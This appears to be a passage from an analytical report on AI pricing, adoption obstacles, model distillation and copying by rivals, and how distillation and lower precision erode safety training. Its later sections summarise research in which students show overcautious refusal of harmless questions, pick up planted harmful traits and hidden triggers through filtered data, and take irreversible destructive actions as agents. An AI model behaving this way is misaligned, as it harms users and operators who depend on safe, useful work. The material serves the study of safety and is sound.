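Lower prices reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, according to its accounts. Nolan says this includes discounts written into contracts as well as the lower prices of new models. At the old prices, revenue would have been about $17.6 billion, so the average price fell by about 3.4% while use, valued at the old prices, grew by 52%. For the price cut to explain all of that growth, the elasticity would have to be about 12. With an elasticity of 1.1, it would explain about 4 of the 52 percentage points, and with 0.29, only 1.

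Nearly all of the growth must therefore have come from something else, such as better models, new customers, looser usage limits and agents taking on longer jobs. This gives some support to the rival view that use depends more on what models can do than on price. The support is limited because the 3.4% is an average across all of Anthropic's products and doesn't capture savings from models that finish a job with fewer tokens.

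The size of Anthropic's margin also casts doubt on the 0.29. A seller facing an elasticity below 1 could always increase its profit by raising prices, since revenue would go up and serving costs would go down. The standard rule for a company that sets its price to maximise current profit is

$$\frac{P - c}{P} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon},$$

where $c$ is the cost of serving one more unit. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers in the first half of 2026, when its revenue was $16.3 billion. That is a margin of about 85%, which corresponds to an elasticity of 1.17, close to the marketplace estimate. The match may be partly luck. Anthropic was short of chips for much of that period and may care more about growth than about this year's profit, and the elasticity in the rule includes customers lost to competitors.

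Serving customers takes only about 15 cents of each dollar they pay Anthropic. If Anthropic halved its prices and its serving cost per token stayed the same, it would still have a margin of about 70% on each request, but it would find it much harder to pay for research. So when businesses complain about the bill or use less Claude because of it, serving costs are only a small part of the price they are responding to.

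### Cost compared with other obstacles

When surveys ask firms what limits their use of AI, cost usually ranks behind other obstacles. *Rising token costs and governance force AI adoption strategy rethink* (Tredger, 2026) reports that 75% of the Cloudera survey's 525 respondents in Europe, the Middle East and Africa named governance as a barrier, and 45% named the cost of tokens and inference. Cloudera sells data governance tools, so it had a reason to ask about governance. Still, 85% of the same group had limited or redesigned some use of AI because of rising token consumption. At least 40% of the group therefore did so without naming cost as a barrier, which suggests that they found the problem manageable.

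Governance here means deciding who may use which data for what. Warren Olivier, a regional vice-president at Cloudera, said that each new use has to wait until someone has approved its data sources, decided who may read the results and planned for mistakes. Companies often do this work by hand for each project and may repeat it for every cloud service or data centre involved. Rules about where data may be stored also influenced where 82% of the respondents ran their AI work.

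Cheaper tokens would not shorten these approvals. Approvals also cost about the same whether ten employees or ten thousand will use the result, so they are a bigger burden for small firms. This may help explain why adoption is much higher among large firms.

European firms that don't use AI cite a lack of expertise more often than cost. Among firms with 50 to 249 employees, 10.51% cited a lack of expertise, 6.38% cited technical problems such as incompatible systems, and 5.67% cited cost, according to Euronews (2026), which used Eurostat data for 2025. These percentages probably count every firm of that size, including those that use AI and those that have never considered it. Among EU firms that had considered AI and decided against it, 70.89% cited a lack of expertise in 2024, according to Eurostat figures reported by the Bulgarian chamber of commerce (BCCI).

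Denmark and Finland are among the countries where firms complain most about a lack of expertise, although they also have the highest AI adoption. A likely reason is that more of their firms have tried to use AI and found that they lack the expertise.

Firms that don't use AI have never received a token bill, so when they call AI too expensive, they may be thinking of software, consultants and staff time. For ordinary office work, tokens would rarely be the main expense. If 20 employees each used $75 of Claude a month, the firm would pay $18,000 a year, much less than the salary of one person hired to get it working.

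Reliability is another obstacle. According to Rijo, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its models can make up false answers, that usage limits can change, and that it may retire models that customers have built their processes on. Lower prices wouldn't fix these problems either, though they could let customers afford a second model to check the work.

The evidence on returns is also weak. In an October Gartner survey of 2,002 chief information officers, only 13% reported significant or transformative value from AI, although 81% reported faster decisions, Blake writes. *AI isn't having much of an effect on company profits* (Hale, 2026) describes the same gap between use and financial results. There are reports of large gains from some individual projects. According to Sacra, the accounting firm PwC cut an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days, but PwC sells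 Claude-based services to its clients.

Unclear returns are hard to separate from cost, because a manager who doesn't know what a tool is worth can't tell whether it is too expensive. At the $120 an hour used earlier, Uber's cap of $1,500 a month equals the cost of 12.5 hours of an engineer's time, or about 8% of a working month. The spending pays off if AI saves each engineer at least that much time. Halving token prices would lower the threshold to about 6 hours, but it wouldn't solve Macdonald's difficulty, which was that Uber couldn't show what its engineers had gained.

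## How distillation makes cheap models, and who gets which model

A business that sends its easy work to a small model saves money only if the model does that work well enough. Small models now often do, partly because of distillation, which means training a cheap "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The teacher may be too expensive to offer to everyone, but the student can have much of its ability and cost much less to run.

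### How a student learns from a teacher

Developers usually distil a language model in four steps:

1. They collect a large number of prompts, often hundreds of thousands.
2. The teacher answers each prompt, usually writing out its reasoning as well as the answer.
3. They throw away bad answers, such as maths solutions that reach the wrong result.
4. They train the student to predict the remaining text one token at a time, which is how language models learn from any text.

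A developer that owns the teacher can also train the student to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token. Suppose the teacher completes "She poured the coffee into a" with "cup" 60% of the time, "mug" 30% and "thermos" 9%. A written answer contains only one of these words, so the student would need about 800 written answers to learn that "thermos" has a 9% chance, give or take a percentage point. It can get the same information from a single example that includes the probabilities.

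Averaging the predictions of many models improves accuracy, but running them all can take too much computation to serve a large number of users. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained one small model to imitate the probabilities that the large ones predict. In their example, a good classifier shown a photo of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a much smaller one, and the difference is useful information about which objects look alike.

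These probabilities are normally too small to affect training, so the method first softens them. The classifier gives each class $i$ a score $z_i$ and turns the scores into probabilities with

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is a number called the temperature, normally 1. Suppose the teacher's scores are 10 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and −2 for carrot:

| | BMW | Garbage truck | Carrot |
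|---|---|---|---|
| $T = 1$ | 99.75% | 0.25% | 0.0006% |
| $T = 4$ | 78.6% | 17.5% | 3.9% |

The student then learns by minimising a weighted average of two errors:

$$L = (1 - w)\,T^2\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln q_i\right) + w\,(-\ln q_y).$$

In the left-hand term, $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the teacher's and student's softened probabilities. In the right-hand term, $q_y$ is the probability the student gives the correct answer at temperature 1. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a small $w$, so that the student learned mostly from the teacher. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the softening, which multiplies the probabilities' effect on training by roughly $1/T^2$.

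Suppose two students both give BMW the same score as the teacher. One also copies the teacher's other two scores, and the other swaps them, so it gives carrot a higher score than garbage truck. The right-hand term depends only on the score for the correct label, so it is 0.0025 for both students. The sum in the left-hand term is 0.62 for the student that copies the teacher's scores and 0.83 for the one that swaps two of them.

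Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was trained to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made only 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected its bias against the unseen digit, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because it had learned what a 3 looks like from the large network's probabilities on images of other digits.

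### The DeepSeek-R1 students

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is the best-documented large case of distillation. R1 has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek also published six smaller models, to give more people access to powerful AI while using less energy. It made them by training open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, on about 800,000 examples that R1 had written.

Generating those examples was cheap. If they averaged 5,000 tokens each (a guess), R1 generated 4 billion tokens. That would have cost about $2,100 in computing at $0.52 per million tokens, which is what DeepSeek's service cost to run a few weeks later.

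These are the scores of the Qwen students and their teacher on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and on GPQA Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions:

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Largest Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
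| R1 (the teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |

The largest Qwen student has 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as R1, and reached about nine tenths of R1's scores. When DeepSeek trained the same model by reinforcement learning instead of on R1's examples, it scored only 47% on the AIME. At least at this size, a student learned more from reading a strong model's reasoning than from trial and error.

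The student costs less to serve mainly because the chip fetches fewer parameters from memory. At one byte per parameter, the largest Qwen student fits on a single H100, while R1 needs at least nine. But parameter counts exaggerate the saving for a big service. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, slightly more than the 32-billion-parameter student, and a provider with heavy traffic can spread the rest of R1's parameters over many chips. The student helps most when traffic is light or when somebody wants to run a model on their own computer.

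*Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) retested the students and broadly confirmed DeepSeek's numbers. The smallest student averaged 28.4% on the AIME over 16 runs, but individual runs ranged from 18.3% to 36.7% with only the random seed changed. A gap of a few points between two models on a 30-question test is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### Where students fall short

The same retest gives weak evidence that students do worse on unfamiliar problems. The 14-billion-parameter student scored 76.2% on the 2024 AIME but 54.6% on the 2025 one, and the 32-billion-parameter student fell from 70.0% to 50.8%. The 2025 competition took place after DeepSeek released the models, so its problems can't have been in their training data, while the 2024 problems had been online for a year. However, the 2025 problems may just have been harder.

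Rare knowledge is a clearer weakness. Models store facts in their parameters, so smaller models have room for fewer facts, and training on a teacher's reasoning about maths problems doesn't supply the missing ones. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024, GPT-4o answered 38% correctly and the much smaller GPT-4o mini answered 9%. A small model can make up for some of this by searching the web, which uses extra tokens.

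Long tasks are harder because small differences in reliability compound. Suppose the teacher gets 99.9% of steps right and the student 99.5%, and that one uncorrected mistake ruins the job. These are invented numbers, but they show the pattern:

| Steps in the task | Teacher finishes | Student finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 95% |
| 100 | 90% | 61% |
| 500 | 61% | 8% |

The teacher and student would score almost the same on a benchmark of short tasks, but the student could easily cost more on the 100-step job. If the tokens for each attempt cost $3.98 with the teacher and $1.99 with the student, and checking each attempt takes $30 of an engineer's time, a finished job costs about $38 with the teacher and $53 with the student.

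Real agents notice and fix many of their mistakes, so the true gap should grow more slowly than this. Denain's observation that distilled models do better on benchmarks than in other work points the same way, but it is not a measurement.

### Sol and Haiku

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, its mid-range model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, it "nearly matches" GPT-6 Astra, then the company's most capable model on sale, in coding, computer use and professional work. Sol's standard token prices were one fifth of Astra's.

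Outside testing mostly supports this. Artificial Analysis put Sol one point below Astra on its index, at $0.72 per task compared with $3.26. On a separate index of coding agents, Sol at its second-highest effort setting scored one point above Astra for less than 15% of the cost per task. These results are evidence against the worry about long tasks, at least for tasks as long as those in the benchmarks. Factual knowledge remains a weak point. Sol's hallucination rate on one knowledge test was 54%, meaning that when it didn't know the right answer, it gave a wrong one 54% of the time.

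Sol may be a distilled version of Astra, but that is only an inference. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that when OpenAI cut prices for the previous Sol and for Luna a week earlier, it attributed the cuts to improvements in inference and caching. Cheaper serving can explain a lower price, but it can't explain why Sol gained four points on the index in seven days. That gain must have come from more training, and Astra's outputs would be an obvious thing to train on, though OpenAI could also have used more reinforcement learning.

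OpenAI's *Flagship models* now lists GPT-6.2 versions of Astra and Sol. Astra's price has fallen and Sol's hasn't, so Sol now costs a quarter as much per token as Astra instead of a fifth.

Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, its smallest current model, on 7 October. *Claude Haiku 5.5 is here* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that on Anthropic's own benchmarks the model beats GPT-6 Luna and approaches Sonnet 5.5, which costs 20 times as much per token. The previous Haiku cost $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. The new one costs a tenth as much for prompts up to 100,000 tokens and half as much for longer ones.

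*Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that about 90% of requests to the old Haiku were within the 100,000-token limit. But the average saving is only around 75%. For both figures to hold, the other 10% of requests must have accounted for between a quarter and three eighths of customers' spending. *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (Willison, 2026) found that the new model splits the same text into about 1.25 times as many tokens, so the real price cut for short prompts is nearer 87% than 90%.

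Haiku was probably distilled too, but this is unconfirmed. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes frontier laboratories as routinely distilling their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. This is good evidence about the industry, and presumably about Anthropic, but the article doesn't mention Haiku.

### Copying by outsiders

An outsider can also distil a model by buying its answers and training another model on them. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models, while DeepSeek's licence for R1 explicitly allows distillation.

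In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude on an industrial scale, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agents, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding agents, use of tools |

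Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests to hide it. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed, which is the kind of text used to train the R1 students. It also had Claude grade answers, and such grades can serve as rewards for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

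Copying on this scale would have been cheap. At Claude Opus 5.5's list prices, 13 million exchanges the size of the document summary priced earlier would cost about $730,000, while MiniMax spent $142 million on research computing in the first nine months of 2025. Agent tasks use many more tokens than a summary, so the real bill could have been several times higher, but it would still have been a small part of that spending.

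Anthropic attributed the campaigns using internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that saw the same accounts. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. This seems fairly strong evidence that the companies used Claude heavily, but much weaker evidence for Anthropic's further claim that their rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Anthropic favours limits on chip exports to China, and the claim helps it argue that Chinese progress doesn't prove the limits useless.

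DeepSeek also reports that an early version of R1 went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME through reinforcement learning alone, with no examples of reasoning to imitate, so copying isn't the only way to get a strong reasoning model. And 150,000 exchanges is less than a fifth of the number of examples R1 wrote for its student models. The case against MiniMax, with 13 million exchanges on one narrow set of skills, looks much stronger.

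DeepSeek had faced a similar accusation from OpenAI in 2025. In its revised R1 paper, DeepSeek acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but denied adding such text on purpose in the last phase of pretraining. This is plausible, since chatbot answers are common on the web, but the denial doesn't cover reasoning that a company elicits from a model through thousands of accounts.

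A broader defence is that everybody does something like this. Fortune (2026) asked where industry-standard practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate when a company distils its own models, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had taken from pirate libraries. Anthropic took those books without paying, while the accused companies presumably paid for access to Claude, though they allegedly used false accounts to get it.

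The owner of a teacher model has limited legal protection. American copyright protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025, so Claude's answers probably don't qualify. The remaining option is to sue for breach of contract, but a contract is hard to enforce against a company in another country that bought access from a reseller under a false name.

Anthropic has therefore relied on technical defences. It has built systems that look for many accounts sending similar prompts, tightened identity checks for the education and research accounts that fraudsters used most, and begun to share evidence with other laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. It argues for stricter control of chips, because large-scale distillation requires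 advanced chips.

If copying is hard to stop, it limits how long a developer can charge a high price for a new ability. Rivals will sell the copy for less, which widens deployment in the short run. Deployment could suffer later if developers respond by withholding their best models or spending less on research.

Abilities gained through distillation can also pass to models built on the distilled one. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Because Kimi K2.5's parameters are published, Cursor could train it further on its own kind of work and pay only for the computing to run it. If Anthropic's account is right, some of Composer 2.5's abilities may come from Claude by way of Moonshot, though Anthropic didn't say which Kimi models benefited.

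### How far the cheap models trail

One way to measure the lag is to ask how long it takes for a cheap model to match what an expensive one could do. In October 2025 Anthropic said that Claude Haiku 4.5 coded about as well as Sonnet 4, which had been among the best models five months before, at a third of the cost and more than twice the speed (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* makes this its main selling point). The gaps in autumn 2026 were much shorter:

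| Cheaper model | Model it came close to | Lag | Price per token, compared with that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 months | one third |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (September 2026) | GPT-6 Astra | under a month | one fifth |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September 2026) | Claude Opus 5.5 | under a month | half |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (October 2026) | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 9 days | one twentieth |

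These lags understate the real delay, because a company decides when to release both models and may have had the larger one for months before the smaller one was ready. The comparisons also rest on benchmark scores, which hide some differences. Sonnet 5.5 scored two points below Opus 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index, but it wrote more output tokens per task than any other model Artificial Analysis had measured. A cheaper model can raise its score by thinking for longer, but the extra tokens offset some of the savings.

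The lag is longer for open-weight models. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that they trailed the best models by about three months on average, and in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Both estimates use an index that combines many benchmarks. Since the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, the lag is probably closer to seven months than three. It is likely even longer on tasks that take a person days, because of the compounding errors described above, but there are few good measurements of this.

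A lag of several months is short enough to affect prices. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted in July that cheaper Chinese open-weight models have pressured OpenAI and Anthropic to show that their models are worth the extra money.

### Which model people actually get

Developers choose and pay for a specific model, but most chatbot users use the provider's default. The provider's choice of default therefore largely determines how widely the best models are deployed to those users.

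The launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 was a natural experiment in how much defaults matter. Before it, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model had to pick one from a menu. GPT-5 automatically sent harder questions to a reasoning model and the rest to a faster one. Within days, Altman wrote on X that the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the $20 Plus plan.

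The price to the user hadn't changed, so price can't have kept people away from reasoning models. Most of them had probably never opened the model menu. Some of the increase may have come from curiosity about a new release, and free users had little access to reasoning models beforehand.

Reasoning does cost the provider more, because it uses many more tokens. Once free users reached a limit on GPT-5 messages, OpenAI switched them to a smaller version, GPT-5 mini. In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had stopped automatically choosing between fast and reasoning models for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan. These users now got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast version, unless they asked for reasoning themselves. Serving cost is one likely motive. Another is that many people dislike waiting for an answer to a simple question.

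GPT-6.1 Sol went first to paying customers, and only in ChatGPT Work and Codex, not in ordinary chat, according to AI Watch's *OpenAI、Astra並み性能を5分の1の価格で実現した「GPT-6.1 Sol」をリリース* (2026) ("OpenAI releases GPT-6.1 Sol, with Astra-class performance at a fifth of the price"). OpenAI's rate card for business customers lists the older GPT-6 Sol as the model behind GPT-6 in chat. So somebody who selected "GPT-6" in ChatGPT was using the mid-range model, not Astra, whose tokens cost five times as much. This probably made little difference for most questions, because Sol was only a few points behind Astra and few people ask a chatbot questions that need the best model.

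Anthropic includes its strongest generally available model, Fable 5.2, in its paid plans, while it made Haiku 4.5 available to all users, including free ones, on launch day.

Businesses that buy tokens have more choice, and can accept slower responses in exchange for a better model. OpenAI charges 40% less for GPT-6.2 Astra if the customer will wait up to eight hours. This lowers the price to $24 per million output tokens, still more than twice Sol's standard price.

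DeepSeek V4.1 Flash handled a quarter of OpenRouter's traffic in early November, which suggests that many developers choose cheap models when the choice is theirs. But OpenRouter's customers are price-conscious and not typical of the market, and it measures share by tokens rather than revenue. A model that handles a quarter of the tokens at a fiftieth of its rivals' price per token earns less than 1% of the revenue.

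## What cheaper models keep and lose of their safety training

Many of the cheap models people use are distilled from larger models or run at lower numerical precision. Either step can weaken the effects of safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends, but developers can repair the damage. Most of the evidence suggests that a model's safety depends less on its size than on how much safety work its developer did.

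### Why safety training can wear off

A student model learns only what its training examples show. If a teacher model writes hundreds of thousands of solutions to maths and coding problems, the student gets better at maths and coding but learns nothing about when to refuse. If the student already had safety training, the new examples can weaken it, because training on them changes the same parameters.

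*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that a small amount of extra training can undo much of a model's safety training. The study tested a Llama 2 chat model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 330 harmful instructions after extra training. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost under 20 cents, removed most of its refusals. Ordinary instruction data with nothing harmful in it also weakened both models' safety, though less. A company that adapts a model into a tutor for schoolchildren could therefore make it less safe by accident.

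Distillation can have the same effect. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, took three small chat models that already had safety training and distilled each from a larger safety-trained model of the same family, using about 15,000 harmless examples. They did this twice, with and without the special markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests, on the test where it changed most:

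| Student | Before | Distilled without chat markers | Distilled with chat markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 12% | 30% | 40% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 16% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 18% | 18% | 31% |

On other tests, some of the changes were only a point or two. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the format of the student's training data is the main cause, but their own follow-up doesn't fit this well. Llama's rate stayed between 11% and 13% when teacher and student used different formats, whichever of the two had the markers, and rose sharply only when the formats matched. The damage is real, but nobody has fully explained how it depends on these technical details.

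Even training on refusals can make a model less safe. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to make three small models copy the caution of OpenAI's o1-mini by training them on about 28,000 of its answers to harmful prompts in ten languages. The share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for a Gemma model and from 5.7% to 8.3% for a Qwen model, and did not change significantly for a Llama model. About a third of o1-mini's answers were careful discussions of sensitive subjects instead of plain refusals. Removing these reduced the loss of safety and in some cases reversed it, but the small models still got worse at maths.

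### The R1 students

The six models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 in January 2025 are the most closely studied case. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, compared the 70-billion-parameter student with Llama 3.3, the model DeepSeek built it from. They measured how often each responded safely to four sets of harmful requests:

| Model | General harms | Cyberattacks | Misuse of a code tool | Phishing |
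|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (the starting point) | 53% | 27% | 70% | 4% |
| R1 student, 70 billion | 46% | 22% | 43% | 0% |
| R1 (the teacher) | 52% | 7% | 50% | 0% |
| OpenAI's o3-mini | 70% | 81% | 95% | 95% |

The student was less safe than Llama 3.3 on every test. But Llama was not very safe to begin with, and its results were much closer to the student's than to o3-mini's.

A Chinese-language evaluation gave a more mixed result. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) at the telecoms company China Unicom tested all six students against chat models from the families DeepSeek had used. Four students were 3.5 to 9.8 percentage points worse at identifying risky content in multiple-choice questions, and two were better. But when asked risky questions directly, four of the six students gave harmful answers less often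 than the models they were compared with. The 70-billion-parameter student gave harmful answers 3.5% of the time, compared with 6.9% for Llama 3.3.

Most of these comparisons aren't clean tests of whether distillation removes safety training. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists only the 70-billion-parameter student as starting from a chat model, which would already have had safety training. The other five apparently started from versions without it, so their scores reflect the safety training DeepSeek never added more than any that distillation removed.

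Jiang and colleagues also found that larger models responded safely more often to direct requests that break common usage policies. On about 310 such requests, the share of safe responses was 19% for the smallest student, 36% for the 7-billion-parameter one, 51% at 32 billion, 55% at 70 billion and 85% for R1. On prompts written to get round refusals, the students' shares ranged only from 49% to 67%, and R1's was 63%.

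Turning off the student models' reasoning made them far safer. When Jiang and colleagues forced the 7-billion-parameter student to answer without reasoning first, its share of safe responses to direct requests rose from 36% to nearly 100%. Part of the gain comes from the scoring, which also counted unsafe text in the reasoning. But that can't explain most of the gain, because only 22% of responses across the R1 models had unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer. Providers save money by giving free users a fast version without reasoning, and for models like these that version may also be safer.

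### Putting safety back, and what it costs

Developers can add safety examples to the student's training. Jiang and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter student answer 50,000 prompts five times each, and kept a prompt only if an automatic checker judged all five answers safe. This left 40,000 examples. They trained the 7-billion-parameter student on these and, separately, on answers to the same prompts from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that refuses readily and doesn't write out its reasoning:

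| Training of the 7-billion student | Safe responses to direct requests | Coding score | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 36% | 39% | 83% |
| Answers with reasoning (SafeChain) | 53% | 40% | 84% |
| GPT-3.5's answers | 95% | 15% | 79% |

Training the student on GPT-3.5's answers made it much safer but ruined its coding. Training it on the SafeChain examples preserved its ability, but it still responded unsafely to almost half of the requests.

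Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, dispute the claim that SafeChain training does not reduce reasoning accuracy. They tested s1.1, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that answered 60% of harmful questions. Training it on 1,000 SafeChain examples lowered that rate to 31%, but also lowered its average accuracy on three reasoning tests from 63% to 56%. Training it on 1,000 short refusals instead lowered the rate to 0.8% and accuracy to 32%, below the 41% of the ordinary chat model from which s1.1 was built.

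The two studies may not conflict. More than half of the full SafeChain set consists of harmless prompts with helpful answers, while Huang and colleagues used only harmful prompts and went through them five times. The source of the examples also seems to matter. When Huang and colleagues gave the same training to DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, a close relative of the model that wrote SafeChain, it lost only one point on their science test. Its safety also improved less, with harmful answers falling from 51% to 42%.

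Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RealSafe-R1*, took this further by having R1 itself write the safety examples. They asked R1 to refuse whenever it noticed a clear risk while reasoning, discarded answers without an explicit refusal, and trained five of the students on the remaining 15,000. Here is what happened to harmful requests (scored from 0 to 1, where lower is safer), to the average score on five ability tests, and to the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that got a full answer:

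| Student | Harmful score | Ability | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.62 → 0.00 | 38 → 37 | 78% → 18% |
| 7 billion | 0.44 → 0.00 | 56 → 56 | 90% → 10% |
| 8 billion | 0.36 → 0.00 | 54 → 55 | 91% → 57% |
| 14 billion | 0.30 → 0.00 | 66 → 69 | 94% → 75% |
| 32 billion | 0.25 → 0.00 | 70 → 70 | 94% → 79% |

The student models kept their ability but began to refuse harmless questions. The paper calls this increase slight, which is hard to accept when the 7-billion-parameter student fully answered only one harmless question in ten. The problem was worst in the two smallest students, so a developer may find it hardest to make its cheapest models both safe and useful. However, the questions were chosen to sound dangerous, and ordinary users would see far fewer refusals.

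The China Unicom team tried to avoid the trade-off by mixing safety examples with ordinary reasoning problems, about 50,000 in all. The team reports that accuracy at identifying risky content rose by about 11 points without a significant loss of reasoning ability. *SAVeR²* (late 2026) describes a method that first teaches a model to reason about safety, then selects training examples of moderate difficulty, then uses reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.

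Computing is the smallest obstacle to these repairs. If R1's 15,000 safety examples averaged 5,000 tokens each, the length guessed earlier for its reasoning examples, generating them would have cost DeepSeek about $40. Huang and colleagues' slower training run took 15 minutes on eight chips, which would cost less than $15 even at the highest chip rent quoted earlier. The model's lost ability and users' annoyance may deter developers more.

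### Traits that pass through unrelated data

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that a student model can pick up harmful behaviour from its teacher even after every harmful example is deleted from the training data. The researchers prompted a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything except numbers in a strict format, then trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The student's preference for owls rose substantially, although the training data never mentioned them. The same method passed on broadly harmful behaviour, through numbers and through correct solutions to maths problems.

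Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. If teacher and student start from the same parameters, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the output is about. In their experiments, the effect mostly disappeared when the two models started from different parameters. The numbers seem to carry a pattern specific to one model that other models can't pick up and that filtering the data by meaning won't remove.

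The 2026 replications confirm the effect but suggest that it is fragile:

- Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, found a strong effect in a Qwen model, a weaker one in Gemma and almost none in Ministral, a model from Mistral. In the most extreme case, Qwen's rate of naming Donald Trump as its favourite politician went from 0.06% to 78%.
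- Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect vanished when they trained all of a model's parameters. It appeared only with LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small add-on. It also faded when the test used a different system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) from the training. A Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the original prompt and 13% with none, compared with 9% before training.

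Cloud and colleagues saw the effect most reliably in customers' versions of OpenAI's models, but Nief and colleagues couldn't examine how OpenAI trains those versions. Still, a large company that distils a model on hundreds of thousands of varied examples probably trains all the parameters, which makes the effect less likely. A small model also can't start from the same parameters as a much larger teacher.

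Agents give more cause for concern. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher agent to prefer deleting things, had it carry out safe tasks, and removed every record that mentioned deletion. Students trained on the remaining records chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. When the agents could investigate before acting, 34% of the students' attempts ended in irreversible destruction, compared with 6%. The effect also appeared when the teacher was larger or smaller than the student, so a difference in size is less reassuring. But all the training used LoRA, and three runs of the same experiment gave rates from 9% to 60%. On a more realistic benchmark of command-line tasks, a different unwanted behavior appeared in 7.7% of cases.

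These experiments start with a teacher that has a deliberately planted fault. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that abilities and hidden triggers can pass from teacher to student in the same way, but notes that companies probably use much larger and more varied data for distillation. For ordinary cheap models, the simpler and better-established danger is that their training included too few safety examples.

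### Lower precision

According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), earlier studies generally found that running a model at lower precision weakens its safety, but refusals can become more or less frequent, and moderately reducing precision to 4 bits sometimes preserves a model's trustworthiness.

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports tests of a related saving, in which a provider stores the context of a conversation at lower precision and leaves the parameters alone. These are the shares of 320 harmful requests that each model refused:

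| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 65% | 64% | 65% | 77% | 35% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 73% | 72% | 73% | 72% | 13% |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | 52% | 51% | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Mixtral | 38% | 36% | 38% | 36% | 7% |

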